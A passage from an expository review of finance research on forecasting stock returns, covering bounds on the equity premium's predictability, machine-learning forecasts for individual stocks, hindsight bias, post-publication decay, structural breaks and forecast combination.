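Shared volatility is a more realistic problem. Stock returns and many of the predictors become volatile in the same periods. In Nagel's short windows, volatile predictors reduce the weights. If something similar happens here, the largest shocks get the smallest weights, and the forecast contains less noise than the formula assumes. For example, suppose that half of all months are calm, with a shock variance of 0.5, and the other half are turbulent, with a variance of 1.5. Let the squared weights on turbulent months be half as large as those on calm ones. The noise in the forecast is then 17% lower than $\sigma^2L$. With $L = 4$ and no true predictability, the out-of-sample R² would be −333%, and the formula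 would give a minimum of

$$\frac{-3.33 + 4}{5} = 13\%$$

Chen and colleagues divide returns by their recent volatility to reduce this problem, but a 36-month average adjusts slowly when a crisis begins.

Their simulations cannot settle the matter, because they kept the historical predictors and generated artificial returns with shocks that were independent of those predictors by construction. The bound worked well with these random shocks, some of which had changing volatility. A better test would generate unpredictable returns, let them move the valuation ratios, and make both volatile in the same periods. If the formula still gave a minimum near zero, the 20% estimate would be much more convincing.

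The results for other variables offer some support for the bound. The table shows the higher of the two lower bounds, after allowing for sampling error, and the best out-of-sample R² against zero from any of Chen and colleagues' models.

| Variable forecast | Lower bound on true R² (%) | Best out-of-sample R² (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dividend payout ratio | 67 | 42 |
| Earnings-price ratio | 38 | 15 |
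| Default yield spread | 27 | 14 |
| Treasury bill rate | 10 | 10 |
| Dividend-price ratio | 33 | 2 |
| Long-term bond yield | 27 | 1 |
| Book-to-market ratio | 23 | 0 |
| Market return | 19 | 2 |
| Stock variance | 17 | 0 |

Across all the series, one of the bounds had a correlation of 0.80 with the best results from the more flexible models, so it seems to identify variables that are easier to forecast. But the models had almost no success in forecasting the variables in the last five rows, four of which come directly from share prices or returns, where the independence assumption is least plausible. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the true relations may be too complex for their models or for the available data, which would produce the same pattern.

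### Predictability that nobody can learn

Even if the true R² is 20%, forecasters may be unable to use it. Suppose the signal is spread evenly over 20,000 uncorrelated features. With the 57 years of monthly data that Chen and colleagues used for estimation, ridge regression with the best penalty would have an out-of-sample R² of only about 0.14% relative to a forecast of zero, according to Shen and Xiu's approximation. Reaching 1% would take more than 400 years of data. Chen and colleagues show that no other method, linear or not, could do better if the coefficients are normally distributed with equal variance.

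An investor therefore cannot conclude from the bound that better forecasts are available. A simpler relation behind the same 20% might be learnable with the right model, but the best of their models reached only 2% for market returns, and they chose it with hindsight.

The implied Sharpe ratio of 1.7 would therefore be available only to someone who already knew the true relation. Chen and colleagues point out that investors, like researchers, have to learn from limited data, so returns could remain quite predictable without anyone being able to profit from it.

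## Predicting individual stocks with hundreds of characteristics

A forecaster who would need centuries of market returns can get more data from individual stocks. The predictors are then company characteristics, such as size, book-to-market ratio or recent return, and the main aim is to predict which stocks will do better than others. Shihao Gu, Bryan Kelly and Dacheng Xiu set the pattern for this research in 2020 with *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*. They found that trees and neural networks predicted stock returns considerably better than linear regression.

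Their trading test, now standard, buys the tenth of stocks with the highest forecast returns each month and sells short the tenth with the lowest. Li, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning from a "Universe" of signals*, quote the results for 1987–2016. The neural network portfolio earned 3.33% a month with equal weights, for an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.45. With stocks weighted by market value, it earned 2.26% a month and the ratio was 1.35.

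### How much data do thousands of stocks provide?

Shen and Xiu updated the dataset to cover March 1957 to December 2021. It has 920 predictors and about 4.8 million observations, with more than 6,200 stocks in an average month. By comparison, their equity premium test had 16 predictors and 74 observations.

The count exaggerates the amount of information, because stocks move together. Suppose a forecaster estimates the payoff to a characteristic, meaning the extra return of stocks that are one standard deviation above average on it. The payoff varies from month to month, since cheap stocks, for example, tend to rise and fall as a group. With $N$ stocks and $T$ months, the standard error of the average payoff is roughly

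$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\left(s^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\right)}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the true monthly payoff and $\sigma$ that of the movements specific to one stock. Only the second term shrinks as the number of stocks grows. If $s$ is 1% and $\sigma$ is 15%, thirty years of data on 6,200 stocks give a standard error of 0.054 percentage points a month. Without the group movements it would be 0.010. The 6,200 stocks are worth about as much as 217 unrelated ones, and doubling their number would hardly help.

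This is still far better than for the market as a whole. A characteristic that adds 2 percentage points a year to expected returns would have an expected t-statistic of 3.1 after thirty years, compared with about 0.9 after 79 years for a market predictor with an effect of the same size. Most of the advantage comes from comparing stocks with each other, which cancels out the large movements of the market.

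Having more stocks helps much less with many of the 920 predictors. Gu, Kelly and Xiu began with 94 characteristics, multiplied each by eight market-wide variables such as the dividend-price ratio to get 752 more predictors, and added 74 industry indicators. To learn whether small companies' stocks do better when the dividend-price ratio is high, a forecaster has to compare the returns of small and large companies over several rises and falls of the ratio, and adding stocks does not make those rises and falls more frequent.

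The results for least squares suggest that the effective sample is small. By the rough rule used for the kitchen-sink regression, estimating 920 slopes from a million independent observations would cause a loss of less than 0.1%. In Shen and Xiu's test, least squares had an out-of-sample R² of −1.25% against a forecast of zero. By the same rule, a loss that large corresponds to at most 74,000 independent observations. This estimate is crude because slopes that change over time also cause losses.

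### Shen and Xiu's test

Shen and Xiu used an expanding window, starting with estimates from 1957–1986 data, to forecast returns for 1987–2021. Their R² uses a forecast of zero as the benchmark. They report Sharpe ratios for only four of the methods, using portfolios that put the same amount in every stock.

| Method | Out-of-sample R² against zero (%) | Yearly Sharpe ratio, top tenth minus bottom tenth |
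|---|---|---|
| Neural network, squared penalty | 0.26 | 2.13 |
| Ridge | 0.19 | 1.64 |
| Neural network, absolute penalty | 0.14 | 1.55 |
| Lasso | 0.10 | – |
| Random forest | 0.10 | – |
| Boosted trees | −0.30 | 0.80 |
| Least squares | −1.25 | – |

As with the equity premium, methods that spread small weights over many predictors did better than comparable methods that select a few. The evidence is much stronger for individual stocks. A Sharpe ratio of 2.13 over 35 years corresponds to a t-statistic of about 12.6, whereas ridge was not statistically distinguishable from the historical average in the equity premium test.

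A forecast of zero is a sensible benchmark for single stocks, although it is easy to beat for the market. The stocks in Li and colleagues' test earned on average about 0.73% a month more than Treasury bills. If a stock's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 15%, their past average needs about 35 years of data before it forecasts better than zero, and few stocks have existed that long.

But a model can also beat a forecast of zero by predicting only that stocks in general will return more than bills. A forecast of 0.73% for every stock in every month would have an R² of about 0.24% against zero if the standard deviation of monthly returns is 15%, and 0.13% if it is 20%. These values are close to the R² of the best methods in the table, so the R² alone cannot show that the models distinguished good stocks from bad ones.

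The Sharpe ratios can show whether the forecasts distinguish between stocks, because buying some stocks and selling others removes the average return. They also depend only on the order of the forecasts, not on their size, which is how boosted trees could make money with a negative R². Even a very small R² can be valuable here. If differences between forecasts explained 0.1% of the variance in returns, the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts should beat the tenth with the lowest by about 1.7% a month. Holding hundreds of stocks on each side averages out much of the remaining noise.

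The Sharpe ratios leave out the costs of trading and of borrowing shares to sell short. Equal weighting also puts as much money in the smallest company as in the largest, and small companies' shares are harder and more expensive to trade. In Gu, Kelly and Xiu's results, weighting by market value instead cut the Sharpe ratio by nearly half.

### Averaging 94 one-characteristic forecasts

Han, He and colleagues (2018), in *What Firm Characteristics Drive US Stock Returns?*, applied forecast combination to individual stocks. They forecast returns for 1990–2017 using 94 characteristics that Jeremiah Green, John Hand and Frank Zhang had compiled. Like Rapach and colleagues, they averaged forecasts that each used one predictor, but they ran each regression across stocks in a single month, relating that month's returns to one characteristic measured a month earlier.

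The alternative is a multiple regression on all the characteristics together, with slopes averaged over the last 120 months.

To compare the two, Han and colleagues regressed actual returns on forecast returns across stocks each month. Call the slope $\delta_t$ and the variance of the forecasts across stocks $v_t$. Ignoring errors in the level of the market, the reduction in squared error compared with giving every stock the same forecast is

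$$(2\delta_t - 1)\,v_t$$

The forecasts therefore help in any month when the slope is above one half. The slope is also the ideal shrinkage factor for that month. If it is 0.3, the forecaster should have kept 30% of the predicted differences between stocks, and if it is 2, the forecaster should have doubled them. The table gives average slopes with larger companies weighted more heavily.

| Forecast | 1990–2002 | 2004–2017 |
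|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| Mean of all forecasts | 1.47 | 1.94 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.97 | 2.92 |
| Mean of forecasts selected by lasso | 1.73 | 1.55 |
| Mean of forecasts selected by elastic net | 1.76 | 1.58 |

The multiple regression's forecasts exaggerated the differences between stocks in the earlier period and had almost no predictive value in the later one. The averages understated these differences, as equal weighting usually does, but their forecasts remained related to returns. In the later period, the best combination of the two gave nearly all the weight to the averages.

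Han and colleagues conclude from the slopes that averaging also had the lower squared error. That doesn't quite follow, because months with widely spread forecasts count for more in the squared error. Suppose the slope is 3 in a month when the variance of the forecasts is 1, and −0.5 in a month when it is 4. The average slope is 1.25, yet the squared error rises by 3 in total. This could matter here because each forecast relies on a single month's slopes and will be most extreme after an extreme month.

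That reliance also complicates the comparison with the multiple regression. The average forecast favours stocks with the characteristics associated with high returns last month, while the multiple regression favours those with the characteristics associated with high returns over ten years. Some of the difference in performance may come from using a shorter period of data rather than from averaging.

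On their own, the characteristics did no better than chance in this test. Of the 94 forecasts based on a single characteristic, eight were significant at the 10% level and five at the 5% level, where luck alone would produce about nine and five. Averaging seems to have extracted a signal that was too weak to detect in the individual forecasts.

It is less clear how many characteristics contributed. Lasso and elastic net each selected about 30 a month, and the selection kept changing. Most characteristics were selected in more than 30% of months, but none in as many as half. Han and colleagues infer that most of the 94 matter at some time, but the frequencies are weak evidence of this, because picking 30 at random every month would select each one 32% of the time.

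### Predictors chosen with hindsight

All these tests estimate their coefficients on past data only, but researchers chose the characteristics later. *Real-time Machine Learning in the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (Li, Rossi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the 2025 study, gives the example of asset growth. In 2008, Michael Cooper, Huseyin Gulen and Michael Schill published their finding that it predicts returns. A model that uses asset growth to forecast returns in 1987 assumes that an investor then would already have known to look at it.

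Hindsight improves the measured results in two ways. First, some published predictors owe their record to luck. If researchers publish only results with a t-statistic above 2, a predictor whose true t-statistic is 1 will have a published one of about 2.5 on average. A predictor with a true t-statistic of 3 will have a published one of about 3.3, so the exaggeration is larger for weak predictors. Second, other predictors are real, but an investor at the time would have had to find them among thousands of useless ones.

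To remove this advantage, Li and colleagues built signals mechanically. They took 240 items from companies' accounts and applied 76 transformations to each, such as ratios and yearly changes. After removing duplicates and meaningless combinations, they had 18,113 signals. They fitted boosted trees and neural networks to data for 1963–1986 and tested them on 1987–2019, with yearly updates. They then ran the same kinds of models on two collections of published predictors.

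The table also includes a much simpler strategy. For each of the 18,113 signals, it forms a portfolio that buys stocks at one end of the signal's range and sells those at the other. Every year it ranks these portfolios by the t-statistic of their past risk-adjusted returns, buys the top tenth in equal amounts, and sells the bottom tenth.

| Signals | Method | Monthly return, equal weights (%) | Sharpe ratio | Monthly return, value weights (%) | Sharpe ratio |
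|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,113 unselected | Boosted trees | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 18,113 unselected | Neural network, one hidden layer | 1.08 | 1.16 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 18,113 unselected | Ranking by past record | 0.87 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| 94 published | Boosted trees | 3.57 | 2.35 | 1.52 | 0.72 |
| 94 published | Neural network, one hidden layer | 3.64 | 2.62 | 1.62 | 0.88 |
| 207 published | Boosted trees | 5.14 | 3.64 | 2.32 | 1.25 |
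| 207 published | Neural network, one hidden layer | 4.66 | 3.46 | 2.30 | 1.40 |

Without hindsight, boosted trees still made money, with t-statistics of 6.63 for equal weights and 2.34 for value weights. But their equal-weighted return was 73% lower than with the 94 published predictors. In the 2023 version, the gains were clear among small companies but marginal or insignificant among large ones, where large investors operate.

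Hindsight probably does not explain the whole gap. The unselected signals come from annual accounts, and the models used them to forecast returns a year ahead. The models with published predictors forecast one month ahead and could use faster-moving signals, such as last month's return. Li and colleagues checked one such signal, short-term reversal (the tendency of last month's losers to recover). Dropping it from the 94 predictors lowered the boosted trees' return only from 3.57% to 3.04%, but other fast-moving signals remained.

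They also gave boosted trees every monthly return from the past ten years except the latest. The equal-weighted strategy earned 1.38% a month with a Sharpe ratio of 1.04, so models without a curated list did worse with monthly data too. According to the 2023 version, trading costs would have turned that return into a loss of 0.97% a month. The strategy based on accounting data traded much less, and costs reduced its return from 0.95% to 0.73%.

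The choice of method also matters. Boosted trees also did badly in Shen and Xiu's tests. In this study, signals based on excise taxes and minority interests were among the most important in the trees' forecasts. Neural networks with one hidden layer did better than those with five, whose value-weighted return was only 0.21% a month.

The simple ranking had even higher Sharpe ratios. Like Rapach and Zhou's combination elastic net, it uses past data to choose the signals but not to weight them. Its value-weighted Sharpe ratio of 1.17 was higher than either method in the table achieved with the 94 published predictors, so an investor could have found useful signals without hindsight. The choice of method still involves some hindsight, though, because Li and colleagues adapted the ranking from a 2017 paper by two members of their team.

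The 2025 study therefore puts less emphasis on hindsight than the 2023 version did, and more on how people prepare the inputs. Both explanations fit the results, and the comparison with published predictors cannot distinguish between them.

### What happens after publication

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured the value of hindsight more directly by tracking portfolios based on 97 published predictors beyond the original studies' sample periods. Returns were 26% lower after those periods ended and 58% lower after publication, so a portfolio that had earned 1% a month would have earned 0.74% and then 0.42%.

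They treat the 26% as an upper bound on the effect of data mining, since other things could also have lowered returns after the original sample ended. They attribute the remaining 32 percentage points to investors trading on the published research. Returns fell most for the predictors with the highest original returns, which fits both explanations, because high returns attract traders and are also more likely to partly reflect luck. Returns held up better for portfolios concentrated in illiquid stocks with a lot of company-specific risk, where trading on a published finding is difficult.

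A 26% reduction would lower Li and colleagues' return with 94 published predictors from 3.57% to about 2.6% a month, still far above 0.95%. Luck in the published record therefore explains less than half of the gap. The rest must come from knowing which real signals to use and from the differences in data and forecast horizon.

The evidence that traders caused the decline is weaker than the evidence that it happened, because markets changed in other ways over the same decades. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* finds that the year of publication alone explains 30% of the variation in how much predictors' Sharpe ratios fall, with the fall growing by five percentage points for each later year of publication. Faster trading on new research could produce this pattern, but so could a growing number of researchers searching the same data. Other variables that help explain the decline, including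 the number of operations needed to calculate a signal, suggest overfitting.

### What carries over to the market

The methods rank fairly similarly for individual stocks and for the market. Ridge beat lasso in both settings, and averaging one-predictor forecasts was more dependable than estimating all slopes together. The warning about hindsight also applies to the market.

Gains this large do not carry over to market timing, because the investor makes one bet a month and cannot spread it over hundreds of stocks. Even with a monthly R² of 0.26% relative to the true average premium, a forecast would give an annual Sharpe ratio of only about 0.18 from timing alone. Over 35 years, the estimated R² would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so a test would be unlikely to detect predictability this weak.

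A model that ranks stocks well may also fail to predict the market's return. Han and colleagues measure every forecast relative to the average stock and do not try to predict the average itself. If every forecast were five percentage points too high, their slopes and long-short portfolios would be the same.

Searching a very large set of signals is also much less promising for predicting the market than for predicting individual stocks. The best of 18,113 useless and unrelated signals would have a t-statistic of about 4 by chance. No equity premium predictor in Welch and colleagues' results above has a t-statistic that high, so a search on that scale would mostly find signals that did well by luck. Among individual stocks, real signals can come close to a t-statistic of 4 within a few decades, and the ranking strategy averages over about 1,800 signals on each side.

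## How the gains change over time

All these methods learn from past data, so they work best if the relation between predictors and returns stays the same, which it often hasn't for the equity premium. According to Dangl and Halling (2011), in *Predictive Regressions with Time-Varying Coefficients*, Paye and Timmermann (2006) found several abrupt changes in the slopes on variables such as the dividend yield and the term spread. Several slopes in Welch and colleagues' table also changed sign between the two halves of the sample.

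In *Reconciling the Return Predictability Evidence*, Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh (2006) estimated the slope on the log dividend-price ratio over 30-year windows between 1927 and 2004 and found that it ranged from about zero to 0.5. At a slope of 0.5, a 10% higher ratio predicts a return about five percentage points higher over the next year. Some of the variation in the slope is noise, but formal tests usually reject a constant one.

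### A shift in the normal level of valuations

Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh also split the sample in 1991, and got an odd result.

| Years | Slope on the log dividend-price ratio |
|---|---|
| 1927–1991 | 0.235 |
| 1992–2004 | 0.235 |
| 1927–2004 | 0.094 |

The slope for all the years together is much lower than for either part. A permanent fall in the normal level of the ratio would explain this. Suppose that returns depend on how far the ratio is from its normal level, and that this level dropped in the early 1990s. A regression that assumes a single mean treats the low ratios after 1991 as a forecast of poor returns, although they were normal for the time. If average returns were the same in both periods, the estimated slope is

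$$b \times \frac{\text{variance around the normal level}}{\text{total variance of the ratio}}$$

where $b$ is the true slope. A drop from 0.235 to 0.094 means that the shift accounts for 60% of the ratio's total variance.

The later period has only 13 observations, so the exact match between the two periods is weaker evidence than it looks. The slope is also biased upward in short samples. In Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh's simulations, the bias was about 0.02 for the full 78 years. It is roughly inversely proportional to the length of the sample, so it could be about 0.13 for 13 years. But it would be less than 0.03 for 1927–1991, so it can't explain the high slope in those years. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh also picked the break date after seeing the data, which makes the evidence for a break look stronger than it is.

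Adjusting the ratio for the shift makes it a strong predictor in hindsight. In real time, the adjusted ratio forecast better than the unadjusted one but slightly worse than a constant expected return. The main difficulty was estimating the new normal level from the few years since the break, rather than dating the break. When Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh gave the forecaster the correct normal levels but not the dates, the forecasts beat the benchmark. With a slope of 0.235, misjudging the normal ratio by 20% moves the forecast by 4.7 percentage points, a little less than the average premium.

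### Breaks, business cycles and trading

A structural break is a lasting change in how the economy or the market works, and data from before a break can mislead a forecaster. Lettau and Van Nieuwerburgh mention wider share ownership, tax changes and a calmer economy as possible reasons for permanently higher share prices. Another possible break came in November 1982, when a US rule made it easier for companies to buy back their own shares. After that, dividends accounted for less of what shareholders received.

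Business-cycle variation reverses over time. If investors demand a higher premium in recessions, predictors that track the state of the economy become more useful then, and data from earlier recessions remain useful in the next one.

Investors can also trade a pattern away once they know about it, and re-estimating the model will not then restore it. McLean and Pontiff's results suggest that this happened to many predictors of individual stocks. The case is weaker for the market as a whole. Trading should push a slope towards zero, but it would not normally reverse its sign. Trading on a market forecast is also riskier than trading some stocks against others.

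These explanations are hard to tell apart with so few independent episodes, and a predictor that worked only by luck would look much like one that stopped working because investors traded on it.

### What averaging can protect against

This example uses two models whose forecasts are uncorrelated. While a model works, its forecasts' departures from the historical average are the right size and explain 1% of the variance of returns. After it breaks down, the departures stay the same size but are pure noise. The table shows the approximate out-of-sample R² against the historical average, in percent.

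| State of the models | A alone | B alone | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Only A works | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Only B works | −1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Neither works | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

Averaging halves each model's departures from the benchmark forecast. As before, a model that works then keeps three quarters of its gain, while one that fails adds only a quarter of the error it would add alone.

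If each model works half of the time, either one alone gains nothing in the long run. If one works whenever the other fails, the average forecast gains a steady 0.5%. If they work and fail together, its gain alternates between 1.5% and −0.5%, which is also 0.5% in the long run. So the higher long-run gain comes from shrinkage, and the different break dates only make the gain steadier. If both models fail permanently, the average forecast also loses, but more slowly than either model.

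Baetje makes a similar point, that pooling can help with unstable models if the instability is not too closely related across predictors. Valuation ratios do not meet this condition very well, since they failed together in the late 1990s. Denk and Löffler's finding of more correlated errors also suggests that instability is related across predictors.

### When the gains occurred

Faria and Verona repeated Rapach and colleagues' quarterly test with data through 2022. Over the 232 quarters from 1965, the mean of 15 one-predictor forecasts had an out-of-sample R² of 2.35% against the historical average. The R² was 3.47% in recessions and 1.52% in expansions.

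Only about 15% of those quarters were in recessions, but returns were so volatile then that recessions account for about 43% of the benchmark's squared error and 63% of the total gain (calculated from the three R² values). The contrast between recessions and expansions was much sharper for single predictors. The term spread, for example, had an R² of 6.47% in recessions and −9.57% in expansions. Averaging removed the losses in expansions.

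The sample has too few recession quarters to be sure that the difference is real. The 3.47% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, by the rough formula used earlier. Forecasters also don't know at the time that a recession has begun. The committee that dates US recessions took 11 months to announce that the economy had peaked in December 2007.

In *Out-of-Sample Predictability of the Equity Risk Premium*, de Almeida, Fuertes and Hotta (2025) averaged monthly forecasts from 12 predictors. The R² relative to the historical average was 0.81% for 1966–2017, 0.41% for 1976–2017 and 0.66% for 2000–2017. If squared errors were about the same size throughout, these figures imply an R² of roughly 2.5% for 1966–1975, 0.2% for 1976–1999 and 0.7% for 2000–2017. The first ten of the 52 years would then have produced almost 60% of the total gain.

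*Robust Forecast Combination for Elusive Return Predictability*, by Yin and Procasky, gives a finer breakdown. Its monthly forecasts use 14 predictors, and the benchmark is a constant expected premium. The figures are out-of-sample R², in percent.

| Method | 1957–1968 | 1969–1980 | 1981–1992 | 1993–2004 | 2005–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.74 | 5.09 | 5.45 | 0.19 | 0.83 |
| Ridge | 0.48 | 3.58 | 3.13 | −0.24 | 1.16 |
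| Elastic net | 0.25 | −1.06 | 4.58 | 0.77 | 1.19 |
| Lasso | −1.01 | −0.38 | −0.78 | −0.80 | −0.63 |
| Principal components | −7.85 | 2.63 | 5.75 | −6.13 | −3.80 |

The levels are suspiciously high. Over the full period, equal weights scored 2.84% a month, more than three times the figure in de Almeida and colleagues' study. Faria and Verona's 2.35% a quarter also corresponds to only about 0.8% a month, because the signal from slow-moving predictors grows roughly in line with the horizon. The studies' results also differ for the 1980s, but they all show only small gains from equal weights since the 1990s.

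After 2005, equal weights and ridge still did slightly better than the benchmark, while lasso and principal components did worse. Yin and Procasky report that the 0.83% gain for equal weights is statistically significant. But if the forecasts departed from the benchmark by the right amount, that figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points over 156 months, so it is weak evidence of a gain. The period also includes the 2008 financial crisis, and de Almeida and colleagues found that the gains since 2000 were larger in recessions (1.42%) than in expansions (0.25%).

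A rough comparison suggests that the gains then stopped. In Elliott and colleagues' quarterly test, which ended in 2010, the mean of the one-predictor forecasts had an R² of 2.99%. In Faria and Verona's similar test, which ended in 2022, the R² was 2.35%, which implies a gain of about zero over the last 12 years. The two tests used slightly different predictors, so this is only an estimate. But it fits Faria and Verona's finding that, since 1990, an investor using the mean forecast would have held almost the same share in stocks as one using the historical average. Averaging has done little harm in recent decades partly because its forecasts have stayed close to the historical average.

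### Letting the slopes drift

Instead of averaging over models with fixed slopes, a forecaster can let the slopes change. Dangl and Halling use the model

$$r_{t+1} = x_t'\theta_t + v_{t+1}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \omega_t$$

where $\theta_t$ contains the intercept and slopes in month $t$, $v_{t+1}$ is the unpredictable part of the return, and $\omega_t$ is a random change in the coefficients. If the variance of $\omega_t$ is zero, the coefficients never change. Dangl and Halling estimate this model for every combination of 13 predictors and for several speeds of drift, then weight the forecasts by their posterior probabilities, as in Bayesian model averaging.

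In tests on monthly S&P 500 returns from 1937 to 2002, an investor who used forecasts with drifting slopes had a utility gain of between 1.8% and 5.8% a year over one who used the historical average, depending on the period. With constant slopes, the investor's utility gain was 0.2% a year in 1965–2002, and the other periods brought losses of between 1.9% and 5.8%. The forecasts with drifting slopes beat the historical average in both expansions and recessions, but more clearly in recessions.

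Allowing for drift means giving old data less weight, which makes the estimates noisier. Suppose each month counts 1% less than the month after it. The estimate then takes 69 months to reflect half of an abrupt change in the slope, and it is only as precise as one from about 200 equally weighted months. Estimating each slope therefore lowers monthly R² by about 0.5 percentage points. This loss stays the same as data accumulate, whereas with constant slopes it would keep shrinking and be below 0.2 points after fifty years.

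That makes Dangl and Halling's large gains surprising, since 0.5% is about as much as a good predictor explains. Weighting each model by its probability limits the loss, because models with too many predictors or too much drift get less weight. One predictor, the relative valuation of high-risk and low-risk stocks, also played a dominant part. Its success in Goyal and Welch's tests had depended on just 66 months. Dangl and Halling's test ends in 2002, so it cannot show whether the method worked in the later decades, when other gains were small.

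### Pockets of predictability

In *Pockets of Predictability*, Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2023) argued that returns are unpredictable most of the time but predictable in short episodes. They suggested that these pockets arise because investors are slow to update their expectations. Their method works on daily data with one predictor at a time:

1. Estimate the slope from the last two and a half years, with more weight on recent days.
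2. Compare the model's squared errors with those of the historical average over the past year, again with more weight on recent days.
3. If the model is ahead, treat the market as being in a pocket and use the model's forecast. Otherwise, use the historical average.

By the rough rule, estimating a slope from a short window of 30 months lowers monthly R² by about 3.3 percentage points, so the relation inside a pocket has to be several times stronger than usual before the forecast is worth using.

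Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2024), in a replication also titled *Pockets of Predictability*, found that the original code did not follow this procedure. In step 2, it used data from both before and after each date, so the forecaster partly knew in advance when the model would do well. They concluded that correcting the error invalidated most of the original findings.

Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024), in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*, admitted the mistake. The corrected code produced many very short pockets, some lasting a single day, and much of the evidence for predictability disappeared. They then repaired the method with shrinkage, multiplying each forecast by a factor that depends on how well the model did over the past year and never exceeds one third. The new version also caps extreme forecasts and ignores pockets shorter than 21 trading days.

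With these changes, pockets covered between 27% and 32% of the sample. The Clark–West test was significant at the 5% level for two of the four predictors, the bill rate and the term spread, inside the pockets and for none outside them. Trading strategies based on individual predictors earned between 2.7% and 5.5% a year beyond what their exposure to the market explained.

In *The Devil in the Details*, Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) varied nine of the method's settings and ran all 19,440 combinations. In most of them, the forecasts were not significantly better than the historical average. The table shows how changing one setting of the repaired method affects the abnormal return of a strategy that averages the four predictors' forecasts.

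| Version | Abnormal return, % a year |
|---|---|
| Repaired method | 4.51 |
| Allow a time trend when detecting pockets, as in the 2023 paper | 1.65 |
| Shrink forecasts towards the historical average instead of zero | 1.05 |

Farmer and colleagues wrote that leaving out the time trend was "not important" to their results. The effect of the shrinkage target is more surprising, because the historical average is normally a better forecast than zero.

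The 19,440 versions are not independent tests, and some are less sensible than others, so the share that fail does not measure statistical significance. Still, Farmer and colleagues designed the repaired method after the original had failed on the same data, and its success depends on choices that theory does not determine. In the typical version, the abnormal return was positive before 1990 and close to zero in 1990–2016. There is little good evidence that a forecaster could have found pockets of predictability in time, especially in recent decades, though they may well exist.

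### Weights that depend on the state of the economy

If predictors work better in recessions, a forecaster could use different slopes for good and bad times. De Almeida and colleagues do this with technical indicators, the buy and sell signals that Neely and colleagues used as predictors. When enough of 14 indicators agree, the model switches from one set of slopes to the other. The final forecast is the equal-weighted average over all regressions with one, two or three predictors. These are the out-of-sample R² values, in percent, against the historical average:

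| Regressions averaged | From 1966 | From 1976 | From 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One predictor, constant slopes | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Two predictors, constant slopes | 1.56 | 0.31 | Negative |
| Three predictors, constant slopes | 1.72 | 0.19 | Negative |
| One predictor, two sets of slopes | 1.46 | 0.69 | 1.09 |
| Two predictors, two sets of slopes | 1.67 | 0.66 | 1.15 |
| Three predictors, two sets of slopes | 2.00 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

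Two sets of slopes did better in every case, but the forecaster must estimate each set from only part of the data. If bad times make up 15% of months, the slopes for those months have a standard error about 2.6 times as large as slopes estimated from all months. The indicators also give false alarms, changing state between two and five times as often as the official business cycle. Averaging reduces both problems, but the comparison is still inconclusive. From 2000, the advantage of 0.43 points with one predictor has a standard error of about 0.9.

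De Almeida and colleagues also tried models that infer the state from returns and predictors instead of from indicators. These models must also estimate the probability of moving between states, in addition to the slopes. With two predictors and a common intercept, the R² from 1966 fell to 0.50%, a third of the R² with constant slopes.

Faria and Verona split the equity premium and every predictor into four components, ranging from fluctuations lasting a few quarters to those lasting more than four years. They forecast each component separately, average the forecasts across predictors, and add up the four averages. The R² for 1965–2022 was 2.78%, compared with 2.35% for ordinary averaging. It rose to 4.41% when they gave the slowest component a weight of zero whenever five technical indicators all signalled a recession.

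Faria and Verona's rule uses signals that were available in real time, but they chose the rule after finding that leaving out the slowest component helped in the recessions of the same sample. The improvement over ordinary averaging is 2.11%, with a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points.

A more modest option is to weight each model by its past accuracy. Yin and Procasky measure accuracy with absolute errors because squared errors heavily reduce a good model's weight after a few very bad months, which are common around breaks. Compared with equal weights, their method raised the R² from 2.84% to 3.10% for 1957–2017 and from 0.83% to 1.38% for 2005–2017, but neither difference is large enough to rule out luck. Always using the single model with the best record gave an R² of −7.97% for 1957–2017.

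### Start dates and windows

In de Almeida and colleagues' table, averaging three-predictor regressions does better than averaging one-predictor regressions if the evaluation starts in 1966. The ranking reverses if it starts in 2000, when the larger regressions also lose to the historical average. With two predictors and constant slopes, more than 80% of the total gain came from 1966–1975, assuming squared errors were about the same size throughout.

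The length of the estimation window also matters. When signals are weak, a short window adds a lot of estimation error, even though it seems the natural choice when slopes are unstable. Suppose a predictor explains 0.5% of monthly return variance for forty years and nothing after that. The table compares three windows, with and without this break, using the rough rule. It shows the expected R² against the historical average, in percent, at the end of year 50.

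| Data used | Old slope remaining after the break (%) | R², no break | R², ten years after the break |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 years | 80 | 0.33 | −0.49 |
| Last 20 years | 50 | 0.08 | −0.54 |
| Last 10 years | 0 | −0.33 | −0.83 |

Even ten years after the break, the forecaster who uses all the data does best. The ten-year window no longer includes data from before the break, but its noisy slope estimate does more harm than the outdated one from the full sample. If the slope reverses sign instead of disappearing, the three windows score −0.95%, −0.42% and −0.33%. The short window is then the best of the three, but it still does worse than the historical average.

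## Whether an investor could have profited

Averaged forecasts have beaten the historical average only slightly since about 1990. A small gain in accuracy can still make money for an investor, who can hold more stocks when the expected premium is high. Its value depends on the investor's alternatives, so the choice of benchmark matters as much here as it does for the out-of-sample R².

### What an R² is worth

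Campbell and Thompson consider an investor who likes high average returns and dislikes variance. The investor maximises the expected portfolio return minus $\gamma/2$ times its variance, where $\gamma$ measures risk aversion. The best share of wealth to hold in stocks is then

$$w_t = \frac{\text{expected premium}}{\gamma \times \text{variance of the premium}}$$

An investor who knows only the average premium holds a constant share and earns an average of $S^2/\gamma$ above the Treasury bill rate, where $S$ is the Sharpe ratio of the market. One who also knows the predictable part of each month's premium earns

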